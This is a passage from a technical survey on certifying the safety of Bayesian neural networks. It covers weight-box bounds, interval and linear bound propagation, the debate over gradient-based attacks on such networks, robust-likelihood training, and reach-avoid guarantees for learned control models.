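These draws have to be separate from the ones used as box centres. Every centre lies in its own box, so reusing the centres would bias the estimate upward, although the 2020 paper suggests that the same vectors can serve both purposes. If 100 draws gave 100 certified boxes with masses of 10⁻¹⁵ each, counting the same 100 draws would put the certified mass at 100%, when it is at most 10⁻¹³.

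The bound also remains sound if it uses only the distribution of each individual weight. The probability that the weights fall outside a box is at most the sum of the probabilities that each weight falls outside its interval, however the weights are correlated. For 10,000 Gaussian weights and a box extending five standard deviations either side of the mean, the box's probability mass is at least 0.994. This method works well for wide boxes but gives no information once the sum reaches 1.

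For HMC, Wicker and colleagues (2023) used a simpler method that treats the M sampled weight vectors as the posterior itself and sets the half-width to zero. Each "box" is then a single vector with mass 1/M, so the method verifies each of the M networks and reports the share that pass. It needs no Bonferroni correction because distinct vectors cannot overlap. In a collision-avoidance test, it took 0.073 seconds per specification, compared with 0.544 seconds for variational inference.

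The resulting bound is sound for the list, which is the right guarantee if the system draws its networks from that list, but it is not sound for the continuous posterior that HMC approximates. The statistical formulas of the previous section do not directly give a sound bound for that posterior either, because they assume independent draws and successive HMC samples are usually correlated.

### Averaging several posteriors

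Mohammadi and colleagues apply the boxes to federated learning, in which several parties train on their own private data and a server averages their weights. Each party has its own posterior, and the deployed network averages one draw from each. Certifying every party's posterior does not certify this average, because H need not be convex. In the two-weight example, (0, 3) and (3, 0) both give an output of zero, but their average, (1.5, 1.5), gives 2.25.

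The method takes one box from each party and averages the endpoints of the intervals. The resulting box contains exactly the averages that weights from those boxes can produce. If this averaged box passes the check, the product of the parties' masses counts towards the bound, provided that the parties draw independently. The average bound ranged from 22.5% to 46.9% across networks and datasets. Applying the ordinary algorithm directly to the distribution of the averaged weights gave 72.6% to 91.2%. Multiplying the masses accounts for some of the difference, since one combination of five boxes, each with mass 0.9, can add at most 0.59 to the bound.

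### Upper bounds from unsafe boxes

A low lower bound may mean that the Bayesian neural network is unsafe, or only that the method failed to find enough safe boxes. To tell these cases apart, Wicker and colleagues added an upper bound in 2023. Let K be the set of unsafe weight vectors, those for which some input in T gives an output outside S. Every vector belongs to either H or K, so P_safe is 1 minus the mass of K. If K₁, K₂, … are certified unsafe boxes that do not overlap, then

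P_safe(T, S) ≤ 1 − Σ P(K_i).

If they do overlap, S₁ − S₂ again gives a sound lower bound on their combined mass.

A box is unsafe if every network in it fails on the same input, whereas a safe box requires every network to be safe on every input. To find unsafe boxes, the algorithm draws a weight vector, builds a box around it as before and attacks the sampled network to find a bad input in T. It then computes limits on the output for this input over all weights in the box. If these limits lie entirely outside S, every network in the box is unsafe. This last step is a proof, so the bound is sound whichever input the attack returns, although a weak attack means that fewer boxes are proved unsafe.

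The method can miss boxes in which every network is unsafe but no single input makes them all fail. This can happen if changing one weight moves a narrow spike in the output along T, as in the earlier example of three networks with spikes. Smaller boxes help because the spike moves less within each one, but they also hold less probability mass.

In the two-weight example, the input x = 1 defeats every unsafe network. The region where both weights are above 1 has mass 0.025. The region with w₁ between 0.5 and 1 and w₂ above 2, together with its mirror image, adds 0.007. (A proof would start these regions slightly further out, since an output of exactly 1 is allowed.) The upper bound is therefore 0.968, and with the lower bound from before,

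0.919 ≤ P_safe ≤ 0.968.

A user who requires a P_safe of at least 0.90 can accept this Bayesian neural network, and one who requires at least 0.97 has to reject it. A user who requires at least 0.95 can't decide from the bounds. The exact value, 0.948, is slightly below this threshold, but proving that would take more unsafe boxes near the curve.

Wicker and colleagues also use the two bounds to measure how much an input can change before safety is lost. P_safe cannot rise as the ε-ball around an input grows. For a threshold of 0.7, they start with ε = 0 and increase it in steps of 0.01 while the lower bound stays above 0.7. The last value that passes is the maximum robust radius. They then start from ε = 0.5 and decrease it while the upper bound stays below 0.7, which gives the minimum unrobust radius. The radius at which P_safe crosses the threshold lies between the two.

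The gap between the bounds is the probability mass of the weights that no certified box covers. Some of these weights lie in regions the algorithm did not check, and others lie in boxes that contain both safe and unsafe networks. More draws and smaller boxes can reduce both parts, at least for small networks. The rest of the gap comes from boxes that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe but fail the check because the limits on the output are too loose. Wicker and colleagues note that, for this reason, the bounds may never converge to P_safe, however many vectors the algorithm draws. Tighter limits require a better way of passing T and a weight box through the network together.

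## 2020: Checking a box of weights with interval and linear bounds

The 2020 algorithm has to prove that every network in a weight box R is safe on every input in T. With S written as C y + d ≥ 0, this means showing that

min over x in T and w in R of ( C f_w(x) + d ) ≥ 0

for each row of C. Finding the exact minimum is at least as hard as verifying a single network, so Wicker and colleagues compute a number that is certain to lie at or below it. If that number is zero or more, the box is safe.

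They adapted two methods that already existed for networks with fixed weights. Both work through the network one layer at a time. Before the activation, unit i of a layer has the value

s_i = Σ_j W_ij z_j + b_i

where z_j is the output of unit j in the previous layer, or an input if there is no previous layer. If the weights are fixed, the activation is the only nonlinear step. If the weights also range over intervals, every term W_ij z_j is a product of two unknowns and has to be bounded as well.

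### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper limit for every quantity in the network. Suppose W lies between W^L and W^U, and z between z^L and z^U. If one factor is held fixed, the product W z is linear in the other, so its extremes lie at the corners of the rectangle of possible values. It is therefore enough to compute four products:

W^L z^L, W^L z^U, W^U z^L and W^U z^U.

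The lower limit of s_i is the sum of the smallest product for each input and the lower limit of the bias. The upper limit is the sum of the largest products and the upper limit of the bias. ReLU and most other activations never decrease, so applying the activation to both limits gives an interval for the unit's output. Wicker and colleagues noted in 2023 that an activation that both rises and falls can be split into pieces that only rise or only fall. Convolutional layers, common in image networks, can be rewritten as ordinary layers and treated the same way.

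As an example, take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

y = v₁ · ReLU(u₁x) − v₂ · ReLU(u₂x − 1.7)

Let T be the interval from 1 to 2, and let the weight box allow each of u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂ to vary from 1 to 1.2. The bias of −1.7 is fixed to keep the numbers simple. IBP gives these limits:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| u₁x | 1 | 2.4 |
| h₁ = ReLU(u₁x) | 1 | 2.4 |
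| u₂x − 1.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| h₂ = ReLU(u₂x − 1.7) | 0 | 0.7 |
| v₁h₁ | 1 | 2.88 |
| v₂h₂ | 0 | 0.84 |
| y = v₁h₁ − v₂h₂ | 0.16 | 2.88 |

If S requires y to be at least 0.5, the box fails the check, because IBP can only show that y is at least 0.16. Yet every network in the box outputs at least 1 on all of T. IBP's lower bound is too low because it combines the smallest value of h₁, which occurs at x = 1, with the largest value of h₂, which occurs at x = 2, although no single input produces both.

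For a single unit whose inputs vary independently, IBP is exact, because the box contains the network in which all of the unit's weights take their worst values together. Suppose a hidden unit reads a 28-by-28-pixel image in which every pixel has the value 0.5. If the weights have standard deviations of 10⁻³, as in two networks that Batten and colleagues trained to have broader posteriors, a box with λ = 3 lets the weights alone move the unit's sum by 784 × 0.5 × 0.003 ≈ 1.18 in either direction. With standard deviations of 10⁻⁵, the figure is 0.012. A better method of computing limits can remove only the errors that come from combining values that never occur together. It cannot reduce this movement, because some networks in the box produce it.

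### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation (LBP) reduces those errors by replacing the two limits with two linear functions of the input and the weights, one below the true value and one above it. These functions describe how each quantity changes with x, so the bounds can account for h₁ and h₂ rising together.

The products need linear bounds of their own. Inside the rectangle of possible values, W − W^L and z − z^L are both at least zero, and so is their product. Multiplying out (W − W^L)(z − z^L) ≥ 0 and rearranging gives a lower bound on W z. Starting from (W^U − W)(z − z^L) ≥ 0 gives an upper bound in the same way:

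W z ≥ W^L z + W z^L − W^L z^L

W z ≤ W^U z + W z^L − W^U z^L

These are McCormick's inequalities, published in 1976. Their right-hand sides contain no product of two unknowns. The error of the lower bound is (W − W^L)(z − z^L), which is at most the width of the weight's interval times the width of z's interval. If the posterior is narrow, the weight intervals are narrow and the error is small. The opposite corner of the rectangle gives another pair of inequalities, but Wicker and colleagues use only the pair above.

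A small example shows the benefit. Let y = w₂z − w₃z, where z lies between 0 and 1, and w₂ and w₃ lie between 1 and 1.2. IBP treats the two products as unrelated. Each lies between 0 and 1.2, so it puts y between −1.2 and 1.2. In McCormick's inequalities, z^L is zero, and they simplify to

z ≤ w₂z ≤ 1.2z and z ≤ w₃z ≤ 1.2z.

Subtracting gives −0.2z ≤ y ≤ 0.2z, so y lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This range is exact and one-sixth as wide as the range from IBP.

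The activation also needs linear bounds. Suppose the input s of a ReLU unit lies between l and u. If l is zero or more, the output is s, and if u is zero or less, the output is zero. In either case the bound is exact. If l is negative and u is positive, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) lies above the ReLU curve, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below it.

Applied to the network in the table, LBP bounds the output from below as follows:

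- The input of the first hidden unit is always positive, so h₁ = u₁x. McCormick's lower bound gives h₁ ≥ x + u₁ − 1.
- For the second unit, McCormick's upper bound gives u₂x − 1.7 ≤ 1.2x + u₂ − 2.9. The line above the ReLU curve on the interval from −0.7 to 0.7 is ½(s + 0.7), so h₂ ≤ 0.6x + 0.5u₂ − 1.1.
- In the output layer, v₁h₁ ≥ h₁ + v₁ − 1 and v₂h₂ ≤ 1.2h₂.

Substituting the bounds on h₁ and h₂ into the last line gives

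y ≥ 0.28x + u₁ − 0.6u₂ + v₁ − 0.68.

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.88, reached when x, u₁ and v₁ are 1 and u₂ is 1.2. The box therefore passes the test y ≥ 0.5, and this lower bound is only 0.12 below the true minimum of 1.

For a network of any depth, the method computes a lower bound on each output of the form g·x + h·w + k, where w contains all the weights and g, h and k are constants. It also computes an upper bound of the same form. The minimum of the lower bound over T and R can be found without a search, by setting each input and weight to the lower end of its interval if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative.

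Wicker and colleagues write that LBP "usually" gives tighter bounds, but IBP's are sometimes tighter. If W and z both range from −1 to 1, their product is never below −1, and IBP gives this limit exactly. McCormick's lower bound is −z − W − 1, which falls to −3 when W and z are both 1. For a single product, McCormick's bound can be looser than IBP's only if z can be negative, which rules out pixel values between 0 and 1 and the outputs of ReLU units. The linear bounds on the activations can also lose accuracy. Since both methods are sound, a program can run both and keep the tighter limit for each unit.

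### Testing the limits against S

IBP produces an interval for each output. To test a row of C, one finds its smallest possible value by multiplying each positive coefficient by its output's lower limit and each negative coefficient by its output's upper limit, then adding the products and the row's entry of d. The weight box passes if this value is at least zero for every row. A box is proven unsafe for a particular input if the largest possible value is negative for at least one row.

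This test can be very loose for a classifier. In the example y = w₂z − w₃z, w₂z can stand for the score of the correct class and w₃z for the score of a rival. Both scores lie between 0 and 1.2, so comparing their intervals allows the rival to lead by 1.2. But both scores depend on the same z, so the rival can lead by at most 0.2.

Wicker and colleagues avoid much of this loss by folding the last layer into the test. They stop IBP at the outputs z_l of the last hidden layer and apply row i of C directly to the last layer's weights:

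Σ_l ( Σ_j C_ij W_jl ) z_l + Σ_j C_ij b_j + d_i

In the example, the combined weight on z is w₂ − w₃, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying it by z gives the exact range from −0.2 to 0.2, so IBP now does as well as McCormick's inequalities. But folding helps only with cancellation in the last layer. In the network with two hidden units, the cancellation comes from the input x, which both units share, so folding leaves the limit at 0.16.

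LBP needs the same precaution. The program should combine the linear bounds on the scores first and then minimise the result. If it instead turns the bounds on each score into an interval before comparing the scores, it gets the interval from 0 to 1.2 for both and loses the information in the linear functions.

Like the incomplete verifiers for single networks, the check can fail on a box that is safe. The weight box in the table, for example, fails with IBP but passes with LBP. A failed check is therefore no evidence that the Bayesian neural network is unsafe.

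One remedy is to split T and check the same weight box on each part. If T is split at 1.5 in the example, IBP gives lower limits of 0.88 on the left half and 0.66 on the right. Both exceed 0.5, so every network in the box is safe on all of T. Halving every input interval is practical for the collision-avoidance network, whose four inputs give only 16 parts, but a 28-by-28-pixel image would give 2^784. One can also split the weight box and keep the parts that pass, but the box has one dimension per weight, so choosing where to split is difficult there too.

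### What a check costs

For a network with K hidden layers whose largest weight matrix has n rows and m columns, Wicker and colleagues estimate that checking one box takes O(K·n·m) time with IBP and O(K²·n·m) with LBP. The time for IBP grows at the same rate as the time to run the network once. LBP has an extra factor of K because its linear functions in each layer involve the weights of all earlier layers. The estimate for LBP looks too low for networks with wide layers, because every unit has its own coefficient for every input and each new layer has to combine the coefficients of all the units below it.

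In the 2020 collision-avoidance tests, IBP took about 13 milliseconds per sampled weight vector and LBP about 70. Across the four specifications, LBP took 5.3 to 5.7 times as long. The network had one hidden layer (K = 1), for which the two methods' computational complexity formulas are the same, so the slowdown comes from handling linear functions instead of pairs of numbers. A deeper network could show a larger gap.

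LBP may still be worthwhile at five times the computation, because widening a box helps much more than adding boxes of the same size. If LBP can certify a wider box than IBP can, it may gain more from that box than IBP could from checking five narrower ones in the same time. Wicker and colleagues used IBP for their handwritten-digit networks in 2020 and LBP for the 1.8 million collision-avoidance specifications of 2023, with only five sampled vectors per specification.

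IBP can run faster with a scheme by Rump that represents each interval by its midpoint and radius (half its width). The scheme needs only a few ordinary matrix products, whereas the four-corner rule needs the minimum and maximum of each separate product, which standard matrix multiplication routines do not compute. Rump's intervals are slightly wider. For u between 1 and 1.2 and x between 1 and 2, the midpoints are 1.1 and 1.5 and the radii are 0.1 and 0.5. The product's midpoint is 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.65, and its radius is 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75. The scheme therefore gives the interval from 0.9 to 2.4, while the exact interval runs from 1 to 2.4. Wicker and colleagues cite a factor of 1.5 for this kind of over-approximation in the 2024 version of their paper.

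### Exact solvers and tighter bounds

Exact verifiers for fixed weights often use mixed-integer linear programming. They describe each layer by linear constraints and give each ReLU unit a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The solver then searches over the combinations and rules out most of them without trying them one by one. With unknown weights, the polynomial terms mentioned earlier get in the way. The output of the example network contains the term v₁u₁x, and every further layer would add another factor. Batten and colleagues therefore use LBP to check their boxes. (In 2024, Wicker and colleagues described Batten and colleagues' method as based on mixed-integer linear programming, which is a mistake.)

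Giving each hidden unit's output its own variable avoids products of more than two unknowns. In the example, one constraint is h₁ = ReLU(u₁x), and another uses v₁h₁. The problem is then a mixed-integer bilinear program, which some commercial solvers can handle.

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) uses such programs for certified training, to determine how tampering with the training data could affect a network. It calculates the range of values that each weight could reach under any permitted change to the data, and these ranges form a weight box. The final step is to prove that every network in the box assigns the same class to a test input, which is the check described in this section with a single point as T.

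The introductory example has two inputs between 0 and 2 and the output −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Interval bounds put the output between −4 and 2, but the exact range is −4 to 0, because the second ReLU reaches 2 only when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 0, where the first is also 2. On a standard toy problem with two interlocking half-circles of points, the exact programs certified the correct class for 81.4% of test points when each training input could change by up to 0.01. Two earlier methods based on interval and linear bounds certified 71.5% and 69.0%. When the permitted change was 0.0001, all three methods certified between 83% and 84%, so tighter bounds helped only when the perturbations were large. Part of the gain comes from training, where errors build up from one update to the next. A Bayesian box check involves no training, so it would probably gain less.

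Solving these programs is NP-hard, and the number of branches the solver explores can grow abruptly. With 100 training examples per update, it explored 116 branches in the first two updates when the permitted change was 0.01 and 174,552 when it was 0.1. Lorenz and colleagues tested only small datasets, and the method is far from practical for the image networks of 2020, some of which had about a million weights. Research on exact methods for tampered training data continues, for example in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026).

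Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, offer a choice of bounds for the same kind of problem. Their basic version uses intervals, and each interval operation takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary one. For tighter bounds on the network's output, they extend CROWN, a widely used form of LBP for fixed weights, to weights that range over intervals.

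CROWN works backwards from the output to the input, whereas the 2020 scheme works forwards, and the direction can affect how tight the bounds are. Suppose that z in the example y = w₂z − w₃z is the output of a ReLU unit whose input s lies between −1 and 1. The forward scheme bounds each score by a function of s before subtracting one from the other, so it has to use a line below the ReLU curve for w₂z and the line above it for w₃z. If the lower line is zero, the lower bound on y is −1.2, the same as with plain IBP. The backward method first combines the coefficients of z, which gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 in the worst case. It then needs only the upper line, and the lower bound is −0.2, the exact minimum.

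## 2021: Training posteriors that can be certified

Better bounds can certify more of the safe networks in a posterior, but they cannot make a fragile network safe. In 2020, some experiments showed Bayesian neural networks resisting attacks that broke ordinary networks, and a theorem appeared to explain why, so it seemed they might be robust without special training. Later attacks broke the Bayesian networks too. Before those attacks, researchers had already found that the usual training left almost nothing to certify, and had begun to build robustness into the training itself.

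### A theorem about vanishing gradients

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the correct label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and stays within the ε-ball. Against a Bayesian neural network, the attacker can average the gradient over the posterior. If that average is zero, the attacker has no gradient direction to follow.

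Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that this happens in an idealised limit. Realistic images probably occupy only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. A network that fits the data perfectly is correct everywhere on this surface, but the data do not determine how its output changes as the input moves off the surface. For every infinitely wide network whose output rises in some direction off the surface, another fits the data equally well but has an output that falls just as fast in that direction. If the posterior gives both networks the same weight, their slopes cancel.

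The 2020 paper lists this cancellation among its proofs. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, the journal version by the same six people, describe it as a conjecture of the earlier paper and supply a proof. They use the Gaussian-process limit of infinitely wide networks, in which the mean prediction is a weighted sum over the training inputs x_i:

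m(x) = Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i)

The kernel K gives the prior covariance of the outputs at two inputs, and the weights a_i do not depend on x. In the simplest case, K is a function g of the dot product x·x_i. The slope of m in a direction v is then

Σ_i a_i g′(x·x_i) (v·x_i).

If all the data lie in a flat subspace and v is perpendicular to it, every v·x_i is zero, and so is the slope. The kernel of a fully connected network also depends on the length of x, but this only adds a term containing v·x, which is also zero.

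The proof assumes infinite width, the exact posterior, independent Gaussian priors and data on a flat subspace. The slope in directions off the subspace vanishes for any amount of data, but the gradient of the loss along the subspace vanishes only if the network also fits the function there, which generally requires unlimited data. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately for curved surfaces, because for many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction.

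Even where all the assumptions hold, a zero slope does not rule out adversarial examples, because it describes infinitely small steps and an attacker can take larger ones. Suppose the averaged probability of the correct class is 1 − 8t² at distance t from the subspace. The slope at t = 0 is zero, but at t = 0.3 the probability is only 0.28. An attack that starts from a random point nearby would have a nonzero slope to follow.

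The theorem also covers only the average, which can be safe even when P_safe is 0, as in the earlier example with three spiked networks. Bortolussi and colleagues say that the sampled networks can remain vulnerable. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the theorem, wrote that it gives no concrete guarantee for any particular posterior.

### The attacks that succeeded

The experiments that accompanied the theorem seemed to show that the protection extends to networks of ordinary size. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code and found that the attacks had been too weak. They corrected them and repeated the test on MNIST with ε = 0.3:

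| Posterior | Attack | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

One error was applying the softmax function twice. With ten classes, this reduces a probability of 1 to 0.23 and weakens the attack. The networks also produced scores so large that the computer rounded many gradients to zero. Rounding caused these zeros, although they looked like the cancellation in the theorem.

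The code also averaged the gradients of the networks' separate losses, although the decision depends on the averaged prediction. Suppose three networks all give the correct class a probability near 1. Lowering one of these probabilities to one in a billion raises the average loss to 6.9, but the averaged probability is still about 2/3, so the decision does not change. Lowering all three to 0.3 can flip the decision, yet the average loss is only 1.2. Maximizing the average loss therefore favors the first change, even though only the second can flip the decision.

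Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks. On MNIST, an HMC posterior had 99.3% accuracy on clean images and 0.6% under PGD attack, where an ordinary network had 1.1%. They found no significant difference at smaller values of ε either. Their HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, so they leave open whether larger ones would do better. They dispute that the theorem explains the behaviour of real networks, but not the theorem itself.

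The journal version of the theorem was accepted in March 2024, shortly before *Attacking Bayes* appeared, so it is not a reply. It again reports that Bayesian neural networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones, now with ε = 0.1 on MNIST, but its formula for FGSM still averages the gradients of the separate losses. It also reports greater robustness to ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the model. The ZOO result is harder to dismiss, but it is still only a survival rate.

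### The robust likelihood

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, changed the likelihood so that the posterior favours robust networks. The standard likelihood of a label y is the softmax probability σ_y(f_w(x)) at the training input x. Their robust likelihood also takes into account the lowest probability that the network gives the label anywhere near x:

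p(y | x, w) = λ σ_y(f_w(x)) + (1 − λ) min σ_y(f_w(x′)),

where the minimum is over all x′ within η of x. (The general version draws the radius from any distribution the user chooses.) In the main experiments λ was 0.25, so the worst case counted for three-quarters of the likelihood.

The effect on the posterior can be large. Suppose network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 at each training input but only 0.01 at the worst nearby input, while for network B these probabilities are 0.90 and 0.80. Over ten such examples, A's standard likelihood is 2.6 times B's. The robust likelihoods per example are 0.255 for A and 0.825 for B, so over ten examples B's is about 126,000 times A's.

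Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so training uses interval bound propagation (IBP) instead. With variational inference, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector from the current Gaussian and compute the class probabilities on a batch of training inputs.
2. Pass the η-ball around each input through this network with IBP, which gives an interval for every class score.
3. Apply softmax to the lower limit of the correct class and the upper limits of all the others. The result is never above the true minimum.
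4. Mix this probability with the ordinary one, compute the loss and update the means and standard deviations.

Because the weights are fixed within each step, IBP has to handle a range of inputs but not a range of weights. The bound is differentiable, so most existing inference methods, including HMC, need only a new likelihood.

An attack such as PGD could also estimate the minimum, but it can miss the worst input, so training on its estimate gives no guarantee. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, posteriors trained with PGD kept about 80% accuracy under PGD attacks, but none of the test images could be certified. Posteriors trained with IBP did about as well under attack, and the best had certificates for about 75% of the test images. IBP training therefore seems to help largely by favouring networks that are easy to verify. The advantage persisted when Wicker and colleagues checked the results with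 linear bounds, so it is not limited to certification with IBP.

The best certified accuracy was about 73% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, again with ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was about 50% with ε = 1/255, for networks whose ordinary accuracy was around 60%. Standard training gave no certificates on MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10. IBP training roughly doubled the average certifiable radius.

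These certificates cover the averaged prediction of a fixed list of sampled networks and do not bound P_safe. For each network, IBP gives a lower bound on the probability of the correct class and upper bounds on the others. If the average lower bound for the correct class exceeds the average upper bound for every other class, no input in the ball can change the decision. If the system draws new networks for every prediction, the guarantee becomes statistical.

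Feng and colleagues later found that the attacks in the 2021 paper had the same kinds of error as the earlier ones. For an HMC posterior on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack should have been about 6%, not 40%. These errors don't affect the certificates, because they are computed without attacks.

### The price in accuracy

Later studies combined the robust likelihood with weight boxes. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues trained a convolutional network to distinguish two kinds of German traffic sign. With standard training, it reached 98% accuracy, but they could not certify any of the images they tried. With the robust likelihood, accuracy fell to 72%, and they certified the averaged prediction for 53.8% of 250 test images at ε = 2/255.

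The error rate rose from 2% to 28%, on a task where guessing would be right about half the time if the classes were balanced. Wicker and colleagues call the accuracy too low for deployment and attribute it to the difficulty of robust Bayesian training on images of this size. The lack of certificates for the standard posterior does not show that it was fragile, since the bounds may have been too loose.

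In 2024, Wicker and colleagues reported 96% accuracy with the robust likelihood on three kinds of traffic sign, but the guarantees were useful only up to about ε = 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about a quarter of one step in a standard image file, so the ball contains no other image in that format. The data and network differ from those of 2023, and the results do not isolate the cause. Still, high accuracy on traffic signs has so far come only with certificates for negligible changes.

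The trade-off is much better for digits. The 2024 study bounded P_safe for MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. The lower bounds were still informative at ε = 0.1 with the robust likelihood, but were low even at ε = 0.001 with the standard likelihood. Those low bounds are hard to reconcile with the study's test of different network sizes, which gives bounds above 0.7 for all one-layer networks with the standard likelihood at ε = 0.001. In both tests, the robust likelihood allowed far larger perturbations. In the test of network sizes, it gave high bounds at ε = 0.03 until the networks had three wide layers.

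Blundell and colleagues' form of variational inference gave consistently lower bounds than two other methods. Wicker and colleagues suspect that its larger variances caused this by making the weight boxes wider. The robust likelihood does not directly address these variances, because it rewards individual networks for being verifiable, while the 2020 algorithm has to verify a whole box of networks at once.

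### Is it still a posterior?

A certificate describes q(w), which may already differ from the exact posterior. The robust likelihood adds a second difference, because even exact inference with it would not give the posterior under the standard likelihood. Feng and colleagues object that the method "may superficially look like approximate Bayesian inference but is not". Variational inference finds the member of a family closest to the posterior only if its objective contains the original model's likelihood. Replacing that likelihood with the robust one biases the result towards robust networks.

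Wicker and colleagues had already answered that they change the model but not the rule of inference. They describe the robust likelihood as a "well defined probability", to which Bayes' rule applies as usual. Every Bayesian analysis has to choose a likelihood, and theirs encodes the requirement that a label should hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

This defence is incomplete, because the robust likelihoods of all the labels generally do not sum to 1. Suppose there are two classes, and the probability of the first varies between 0.6 and 0.9 near x. The lowest values are then 0.6 for the first class and 0.1 for the second, which sum to 0.7. The missing 0.3 depends on the weights, so it does not cancel out as a constant would. One could fix this by assigning the missing probability to an extra outcome, "no label", that never occurs in the data.

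Another option is generalised Bayesian inference, which updates the prior with a loss function and does not require a likelihood. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) does this for simpler models and calls the result a "robust posterior". This gives the method a sound theoretical basis, but the critics' main point still holds, because the distribution reflects a preference for robustness as well as the evidence in the data. With IBP, it also depends on the verification tool, since tighter bounds during training would give a different posterior from the same data and prior.

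The certificate is still valid despite this objection, because Wicker and colleagues compute it after training, so errors of inference cannot invalidate it. It is also useful to a company that deploys networks drawn from q(w) and needs to know how safe they are. The objection matters to anyone who reads P_safe as a degree of belief, given the data, that the right network is safe. Under a robust likelihood, a high P_safe is only weak evidence that the right network is safe, because training rewarded safety directly.

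The posterior's uncertainty also has to remain useful after training. A posterior concentrated on one safe network would have a P_safe of almost 1 but would not reflect what the data did not determine. Wicker and colleagues tested this in 2021 by running the MNIST networks on images of clothing. After robust training, the predictions were less certain for clothing and still confident for digits. On CIFAR-10, robust training made the predictions less certain on familiar images too. However, the formula they give for uncertainty averages the entropy of each network's prediction. It measures how uncertain the individual predictions are, which can also be measured for an ordinary network, but not how much the networks disagree.

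## 2021–2024: Bayesian models of a controlled system

The certificates so far cover a single prediction. A robot acts many times in a row, and its controller often relies on a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action. If that model is a Bayesian neural network, each prediction is uncertain, and the next one has to start from that uncertain result. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) showed how to bound the probability that such a sequence reaches a goal while avoiding unsafe states. *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) added new ways to choose the actions and more experiments.

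Both papers use a random model of the system and a deterministic controller that maps states to actions. A random controller in a system with known dynamics requires other methods.

### The reach-avoid probability

The state x_k is a list of n numbers, such as the robot's position and velocity at step k. The controller picks an action u_k = π_k(x_k), and the model gives the next state:

x_{k+1} = f_w(x_k, u_k) + v_k

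Here v_k is Gaussian noise, with the same standard deviation σ in each of the n coordinates.

The user specifies a goal set G, a set A of allowed states outside the goal, and a number of steps N. All other states are unsafe. The reach-avoid probability from a starting state x_0 is the probability that the state enters G within N steps and stays in A until then. A run that doesn't reach G within N steps is a failure, even if it never enters an unsafe state. Events after the state enters G don't affect the probability.

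The probability also depends on when the weights are drawn. Wicker and colleagues assume that a new weight vector is drawn from the posterior at every step, which they note is common in the literature. This simplifies the mathematics because the probabilities for the next step then depend only on the current state and action.

A real robot follows the same physical laws throughout a run. If its mass is unknown, a model with the wrong mass is wrong in the same way at every step. Redrawing the weights at each step treats the mass as if it kept changing, so some of the errors cancel. Redrawing fits better when the posterior's spread represents something that does change during a run, such as gusts of wind.

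Redrawing the network at each step can make the probability too low or too high. Suppose 99% of the networks predict that the robot stays clear of an obstacle at every step and 1% always predict a crash. With a single draw, the probability of no crash is 0.99 for a run of any length. With redrawing, it falls to 0.99^50 ≈ 0.605 after 50 steps. Suppose instead that 90% of the networks predict that the robot reaches the goal in one step and 10% predict that it never moves. With redrawing, the probability of arriving within two steps is 0.99, but with a single draw it stays at 0.90. A bound that assumes redrawing can therefore be too high for a system whose dynamics are fixed but unknown.

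*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) uses the single draw, treating the true system as one unknown parameter with a posterior. Its safety measure is the posterior probability that the system stays in a safe set. Its models are not Bayesian neural networks. For a Bayesian neural network, one could treat the N-step run as a single deep network that repeats the same weights in every block, and apply the 2020 method to it. The bounds would probably be loose, since errors in bound propagation build up with depth.

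### Working backwards from the goal

Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. It is 1 if x is in the goal and 0 if x is unsafe. At the last step, N, it is also 0 for allowed states, because no time is left. At earlier steps, the value of an allowed state is the average value of the next state:

V_k(x) = ∫ V_{k+1}(x′) p(x′ | x, π_k(x)) dx′

The density p averages over both the weights and the noise. Working backwards from V_N would give V_0, the reach-avoid probability. Nobody can compute these integrals exactly for a neural network, so Wicker and colleagues replace them with lower bounds.

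They divide A and G into small cells and compute one number K_k(q) for each cell q, which is at most V_k(x) for every x in q. Leaving the noise aside for now, the calculation for an allowed cell is as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector and build a weight box around it, as in the 2020 method.
2. Use interval or linear bounds to find a box of states that contains every possible next state, for all starting points in q and all weights in the weight box.
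3. Find the lowest value K_{k+1} among the cells that this box of states touches. If the box reaches an unsafe state, the value is 0.
4. Multiply this value by the posterior mass of the weight box.

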